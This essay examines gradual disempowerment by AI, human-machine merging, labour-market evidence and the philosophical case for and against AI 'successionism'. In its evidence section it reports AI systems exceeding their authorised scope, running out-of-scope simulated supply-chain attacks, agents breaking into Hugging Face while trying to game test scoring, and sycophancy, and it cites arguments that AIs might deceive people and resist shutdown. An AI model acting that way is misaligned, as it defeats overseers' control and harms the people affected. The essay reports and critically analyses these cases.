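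Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

These changes could reinforce one another. If companies replaced most of their workers and people asked the government to redistribute the profits, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby against redistribution and persuade the public that it was sensible to hand more decisions to machines. When people use one institution to correct another, they put more strain on the one they still control.

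The assumption that governments serve people mainly for their labour is too strong, however. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic while earning enormous sums from oil, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil in 1969. Voting can evidently protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while everyone else still has influence, but nobody knows whether it would protect a whole population in that position.

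*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if wages vanish, people will still own capital and can have AI invest it for them. Competition might push the earnings of AI systems down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those earnings. People with money would also decide which culture sells. A few people would therefore be likely to become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. It argues that the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies probably wouldn't let themselves lose control if their AI gave them accurate information. It estimates that complete disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by machines with the wrong goals.

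This narrows the claim considerably, but it is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* recommends spreading ownership widely before people lose their bargaining power, which would solve part of the problem.

Defenders of the argument also reply that legal ownership isn't the same as power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics point out that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks the problem would disappear if AI always let people correct it. But such an AI could still serve a company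 whose interests conflicted with the public's.

People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies contain conflict and organised opposition. He expects the belief that powerful AI is coming to cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would win, but he is right that a forecast can't leave it out. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons people might fail to coordinate, including Dafoe's mechanism of competition between countries. A slow loss of influence gives people time to object, though each step may seem too small to fight over.

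### Joining the machines

Kurzweil thinks people will avoid replacement by merging with machines. But if this made people a billion times more intelligent, as he expects, the original brain would supply only about a billionth of a person's intelligence, and it's unclear why the machine part would need it.

Moravec described a more radical version in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens a conscious patient's skull and replaces the brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. The patient can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the original, and the surgeon removes tissue only when the patient notices no difference. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine. Moravec thought the patient would survive, because he held that a person is a pattern of activity, regardless of the material that carries it.

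Moravec's view is harder to defend if the surgeon copies the brain without destroying it. The patient then wakes up beside a computer that has his memories. If someone proposed killing him because the computer preserved his pattern, he would have good reason to object. Moravec could reply that the patient has branched in two and that both are continuations of the same person, but that seems to offer little comfort to the one about to die.

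Replacing the brain gradually avoids the problem of having two candidates for being the original person at once. David Chalmers considered it the safest way to transfer a mind because it avoids a sudden break in consciousness. Derek Parfit argued that survival comes in degrees, and that what matters is how much of a person's memory and character continues. On his view, someone who adds a little artificial memory each year could survive from one year to the next but have almost nothing in common with his original self after a thousand years. Growing up raises the same question about survival on a smaller scale, since few adults remember being two.

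Even if people survive as individuals by merging with machines, competition could later eliminate the human part. In 2005 two amateur chess players using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. For a while, people and machines together played better than either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves them. If merged minds had to compete with pure software, their human part might likewise become a disadvantage. These minds would then need laws or wealth to protect it, just as unaltered people would.

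### What the evidence shows so far

The best evidence on economic displacement comes from American payroll records. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), puts the gap at 19%. This is moderately strong evidence that AI is reducing demand for beginners, because the data cover many workers and the gap has widened. But companies also cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, and the losses haven't spread to workers in general.

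In a 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported that AI chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were widely available. More recent work on programmers helps explain why more output from a machine needn't mean fewer jobs. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People evidently still have to do much of the work between writing code and releasing a product.

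None of these studies shows wages anywhere near the cost of living, as Moravec's argument requires, but wages well above that level wouldn't refute it. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Workers could therefore look secure before being replaced, as Britain's horses would have in 1900.

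The evidence on selection is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company blamed this partly on giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Selection for approval did produce a bad trait, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* would predict, but OpenAI noticed and corrected it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers, a small example of users' attachment to a program helping to keep it in use.

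OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority, as Boudry and Friederich would expect a breeder to do. But the previous model, which OpenAI did release, had a related fault. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes tests of an early version without its cybersecurity safeguards. In 29.2% of simulated runs, this version attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. A new model can therefore be worse in this respect than an old one and still reach the market, though with safeguards in place. The figures don't show that anyone selected for the behaviour.

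The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also seem to have had a goal quite different from survival. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. The attack was a serious loss of control, since about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined it. But it is evidence about what training rewards, and only weak evidence about Darwinian competition, because the agents weren't reproducing.

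The most direct measure of gradual disempowerment is labour's share of income. In late 2025, workers in American businesses outside farming received about 54% of the income those businesses produced, the lowest share since records began in 1947. This figure covers less of the economy than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, which is for the whole economy. The decline began around 2000, so AI can't explain most of it.

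There is better evidence that AI could influence culture. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. However, researchers chose the goals in those experiments, so the results show how powerful AI is as a tool, not that culture has stopped serving people. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, but that figure doesn't show how many prefer one to their friends.

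Politics offers examples of both Kulveit's reinforcing loop and Jedlička's resistance. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports regulation. Companies are using AI wealth to shape the rules for AI, but older industries also use their wealth to influence regulation, and people still make the decisions.

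The idea that people will merge with machines has the least evidence behind it. By early 2026 about twenty people had brain implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, most of which let paralysed people control a computer by thought. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that an implant had turned one woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices restore part of an ability lost to illness or injury. No implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent or helped one keep up with machines.

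## Would replacement by machines be progress?

There is little evidence so far that machines are replacing people, but some people would welcome it. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by artificial minds would be acceptable or good. In September 2025 its supporters met at an invitation-only symposium in New York, which the journalist Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though that doesn't show they hold this view. One researcher at a major AI company told Samuel he didn't mind if humans failed to survive. He said AI systems learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them.

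### Children of our minds

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the machines that would replace us our "artificial progeny". People inherit genes and a growing stock of culture, much of it now kept in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass straight from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover. He took the phrase from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that life began as self-copying clay crystals, which carbon molecules first helped and later replaced. In *Robot*, Moravec concluded that people should give these children every advantage and "bow out" when they can no longer contribute.

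The clay had nothing to lose, so it is a poor guide to what people should accept. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to take their house while they still live in it. They can also hope that their children will care about many of the same things. Language models have inherited human culture more directly than Moravec foresaw, because they learn from what people wrote. But a machine could know our values without holding them, as a scholar can know a religion without believing in it.

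Moravec appealed to choice as well as fate. He wrote that people now have some foresight and can, if they choose, "guide the watchmaker's hand", meaning steer the blind process of evolution. His book recommends a goal, which readers are free to reject.

### A succession to prepare for

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

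1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the least secure. The cleverest people rarely rule. Sutton could reply that a superintelligence would differ from us as we differ from chimpanzees, over whom we do have power. But chimpanzees didn't design us or decide what we would want. His conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he predicts succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", which would include people who added some implants and carried on.

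None of the four steps implies that succession would be good, and Sutton told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and living planets, and thinks we should be proud to bring it about. He expects designers, unlike parents, to understand how the intelligence they create works and to be able to change it. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He added that kinship with our successors wouldn't be reason enough to welcome them, since the Nazis were human too.

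Sutton is less guarded elsewhere. He told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *experience beats knowledge*. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, he called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development, one to embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He may well be right if the systems are conscious, but the rights and fair share that people owe a freed slave don't include control of the world.

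### The direction of the universe

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects humans to lose their place as the crown of creation. He finds greatness in being a small part of a scheme that leads the universe "from lower complexity towards higher complexity". Complexity is hard to measure, as Chaisson's figures showed. Even a clear measure wouldn't show that more complexity is better, since tax codes grow more complex most years and few people consider that an improvement.

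Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and turned a similar idea into a programme. Many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles only want faster growth and fewer rules, but the movement's founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, goes further. Vox quotes him as calling it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

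Verdon appeals to thermodynamics. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy will, under some conditions, tend to arrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives it off as heat. Living things are good at this. According to e/acc, civilisations are better at it and intelligent machines will be better still, so anyone who speeds up AI is advancing a process already under way in the universe.

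England's proposal is about which arrangements of matter are likely, not which are worth having. Giving off heat is also a strange thing to value. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. If it reflected 29%, it would turn roughly 1,700 more terawatts into heat, nearly 90 times as much power as all of humanity uses. If producing heat were the goal, covering the Sahara with soot would achieve far more than every data centre on the planet. Supporters could reply that only energy put to intelligent use counts, but then they are valuing intelligence, and the thermodynamics adds nothing to their argument.

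Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the original accelerationism of the 1990s, saw capitalism and technology as one self-driving process that uses people on its way to artificial superintelligence, and he did not promise that it would make their lives better. Mind Matters (2026) quotes an account by the philosopher Vincent Lê, in which Land finds joy in the thought that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". On this account, Land values an inhuman knowledge of reality, to which people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Lê adds that many later accelerationists shy away from this view and hope instead to revive conservative human traditions.

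*“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (Science and Culture, 2026), a hostile summary of the same essay, reports that Lê describes accelerationism as a critique of human narcissism and asks why we keep believing that the universe revolves around us. The question is fair, but if the universe has no centre, that is no reason to value machines above humans.

### Greater minds, greater value

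Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, has a podcast series about how we should define and create a "worthy successor", and Sutton was the guest on one episode (Faggella, in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*). Faggella's argument starts from consciousness, which most people already care about. At the symposium he said that it may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, shouldn't we let it?

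If happy experience is good wherever it occurs, a future with vastly more of it contains more good. That supports creating minds capable of such experience, but Faggella also has to show that we should step aside for them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more pleasure out of every resource than anyone else does. If morality were only about maximizing total pleasure, we would have to sacrifice everything to it, including ourselves. Most people take this as a sign that morality involves more than total pleasure, since we don't think people lose their claim to food because someone else would enjoy it more.

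Maximizing total wellbeing doesn't require replacing people either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that make better use of them and keeping 0.01% for people. This would reduce total wellbeing by only about one part in ten thousand, and people could live very well in an economy many orders of magnitude richer than today's. So a successionist who thinks people should disappear altogether needs a reason to deny them even 0.01%.

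Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says he used to believe in replacement. He still expects machines to surpass people in nearly every way, but asks who decided that humanity was inferior, and by what standard. He calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". He also notes that people, for all their faults, try to preserve many other forms of life, and that machines might not.

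A milder proposal would leave people alive but transfer their power to AI systems. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that these systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and quicker to handle the hard choices of an intelligence explosion. That could be true one day, but before handing over power, people would need a way to tell virtue from a good imitation. OpenAI couldn't get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its authorised scope, which is much easier to check than virtue.

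### What evolution can't settle

The biologist T. H. Huxley was Darwin's most famous defender, but he didn't think people could learn how to live from evolution. In *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture at Oxford, he pointed out that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. He said thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. Evolution can explain how we came to have both kind and cruel impulses, but it gives us no reason to prefer the kind ones. Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by fighting the "cosmic process". In an introduction he added in 1894, he compared this to keeping a garden, which weeds take over once the gardener stops work.

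The philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that Huxley's gardener is part of nature too, and uses some natural forces to control others. Huxley had already accepted that human society is part of evolution in the broad sense. His conclusion still holds, because if evolution produced both the gardener and the weeds, we can't find out which to side with by asking what evolution produced.

Hendrycks makes much the same argument about machines. If competition favours agents that deceive people, as he expects, their success would not be evidence of merit. He also suggests that some agents may take on human traits because such traits appeal to our compassion, and that governments might then give them a right not to be switched off. Selection could therefore produce machines that seem to deserve to replace us, whether or not they do.

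This is a serious problem for Faggella. If less scrupulous machines tend to win, a worthy successor would need protection from the competition that Verdon wants to speed up. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection among AI systems will work this way, but Huxley's moral argument doesn't depend on whether it does.

A *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, accuses people who are relaxed about AI defeating humanity of believing that "might makes right". The accusation fits e/acc fairly well but is unfair to Faggella, who at least asks whether the winner would be worthy.

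### If it really were inevitable

Even if machines were certain to replace humans, it wouldn't follow that this was good, just as it doesn't count as progress that the sun will one day make Earth too hot to live on.

Inevitability would change some of our duties, though. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if people couldn't prevent replacement, they wouldn't be at fault for failing to. A doctor whose patient can't recover can still relieve pain, gain time and help the family prepare. Likewise, people who were sure of being replaced could still try to influence when it happened, how the last generations lived and what their successors were like. Sutton's advice to prepare makes sense on that assumption. But inevitability isn't a reason to hurry, because something that is bound to happen doesn't need a movement to bring it about.

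People can also make something happen by believing that nobody can stop it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man who is helping to build superintelligence at a large AI company and expects a benevolent AI to rule over everyone permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point".

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such views appeal to people in his position. Someone who thinks his work might end in disaster will look for a way to live with it, and successionism lets him believe he is on "the right side of history". This may explain why some people believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can come to a true belief for a bad reason.

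### If nobody is there

George Eliot's narrator imagined successors that felt nothing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly describes a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". If successors would be like that, Faggella's argument fails, because it depends on their being able to feel. Schmidhuber's and Verdon's arguments would be unaffected, which is a good reason to distrust them.

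Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. A language model that describes its feelings has learned from people describing theirs, so its descriptions are poor evidence. Some philosophers think consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, in which case a computer could have it. Others think consciousness requires a living body.

Someone who simply maximised expected value might replace people before finding out whether the machines were conscious, although waiting would be better even by his own standard. Suppose conscious successors would be worth 100 times as much as humanity and unconscious ones nothing. Even with a 5% chance that the successors were conscious, replacing people would have five times the expected value of keeping them, so he would accept a 95% chance of a universe without conscious minds. But if the future lasts a billion years, a thousand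 years spent finding out would take up only a millionth of it. He would also need to find out whether the machines enjoyed their existence, since minds that suffered would be worse than none.

### Consent

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would be imposed on anyone who refused it.

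In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that some people think we should get rid of human beings altogether. "I disagree," he said, "we could take a vote on that." Faggella seems to think most people would vote with Russell. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

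Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because no major technology has ever had it. Victorian landowners who hated the railways got them anyway, but they kept their lives and could still ride their horses. Overruling people who object is harder to justify the more they stand to lose, and they would lose everything if machines replaced them.

Whether replacement would be progress also depends a lot on how it happened. If everyone lived a full life and freely chose not to have children, nobody would have died to make room for the machines. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people would still lose a great deal, since much of what they do, from cancer research to planting trees, has a point only because others will come after them. Machines would have little use for cancer research, but they might make up for part of the loss by carrying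 on other human projects.

### Which side are you on?

Successionists often say that preferring humans is a prejudice. The best-known example is a remark attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page. According to others, chiefly Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, Page argued with Musk at a party that digital minds should be free to take over, and called him a "speciesist" for disagreeing. Vox dates the argument to 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013. Page doesn't seem to have defended this view in print.

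The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for human beings in "The Human Prejudice", a 2006 essay published after his death. He agreed that human beings have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view. We can't fall short of a standard that doesn't exist, so it makes sense for people to reason as people. Williams also thought the comparison with racism was wrong. Racists usually have to back up their preference with false claims about the other group, while someone who helps a stranger because the stranger is human doesn't rely on any such claim.

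Williams then imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that the world would be better without us. If a person argued that we should go along with this, he thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Scott Alexander comes to a similar view in *Should The Future Be Human?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Even if the machines turn out to be provably conscious individuals who care about art and philosophy, he still can't quite accept their replacing us.

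Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", replied that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in ethnic wars, where the question is a terrible guide to right and wrong. Julian Savulescu argued that what matters morally is having the mental capacities that make someone a person, and that a member of another species could have them too.

Singer and Savulescu are right that loyalty has limits, and it wouldn't excuse cruelty to a conscious machine. But a father who saves his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's isn't claiming that she is worth more. Prejudice also needs a victim, and although a mistreated conscious machine would be one, a machine that nobody builds is not. So the charge of speciesism gives us a reason to treat any conscious machines well, but not to build ones that will replace us.

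*A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* tries to avoid the charge. It imagines a man who values intelligence in any form and argues that even he should prefer humanity, because countless rounds of evolution shaped it. That history is a reason for caution about minds with no comparable record. But if Huxley was right, a long history of selection can't by itself make the result good.

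### The dispute of 2026

Samuel's main objection in her May 2026 Vox article is close to Williams's. She argues that value is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This answers anyone who condemns humanity on the universe's behalf, but it doesn't show that our interests outweigh those of conscious machines, which would also be valuable to themselves. She also told the podcast host Sean Illing that successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

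She still thinks the successionists have raised a question that humanists avoid. In a recent encyclical, Pope Leo urged people to "remain profoundly human". In her view, the usual "pro-human" position is that technology should heal people but not enhance them. But humans have always changed, and even farming reshaped our jaws. She wants a new humanism that can help people decide which changes to accept. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also wrote a Substack post about people who welcome humanity's end.

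The philosopher Émile Torres thinks critics like these define their target too narrowly. Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label hides a much wider agreement. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (Torres, Salon, 2023). Torres says most followers of these movements also want posthuman beings to take over, but want those beings to be transformed versions of themselves. AI successionists would build new minds from scratch that displace us "like an invasive species". Torres thinks the two camps disagree only about which kind of human extinction is best.

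Torres is right that replacement by enhanced people could be just as bad for everyone else as replacement by machines. But the evidence doesn't fully support the accusation against particular people. Torres cites Sam Altman's view that people must merge with machines to survive, and a passage in which Dario Amodei writes that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Amodei adds that such copies carry risks, and Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

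Torres argues that enhancement would lead to extinction because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless people who used up valuable resources. This prediction, much like Moravec's about land and energy, may be correct. But people spend money to protect wolves that eat their sheep, so those who are useless and in the way don't always die out. People who hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view" want enhancement for those who choose it and expect everyone else to survive. They may be badly mistaken about the future, but they don't want humanity to end.

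The day before Torres's article *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) appeared, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer's main software. Torres reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI both took the post to mean that machines should succeed us. If they read him correctly, Musk now holds a view he reportedly once opposed in an argument with Page. But he didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards, and the metaphor doesn't imply that they should be replaced, since a computer keeps its bootloader and uses it every time it starts.
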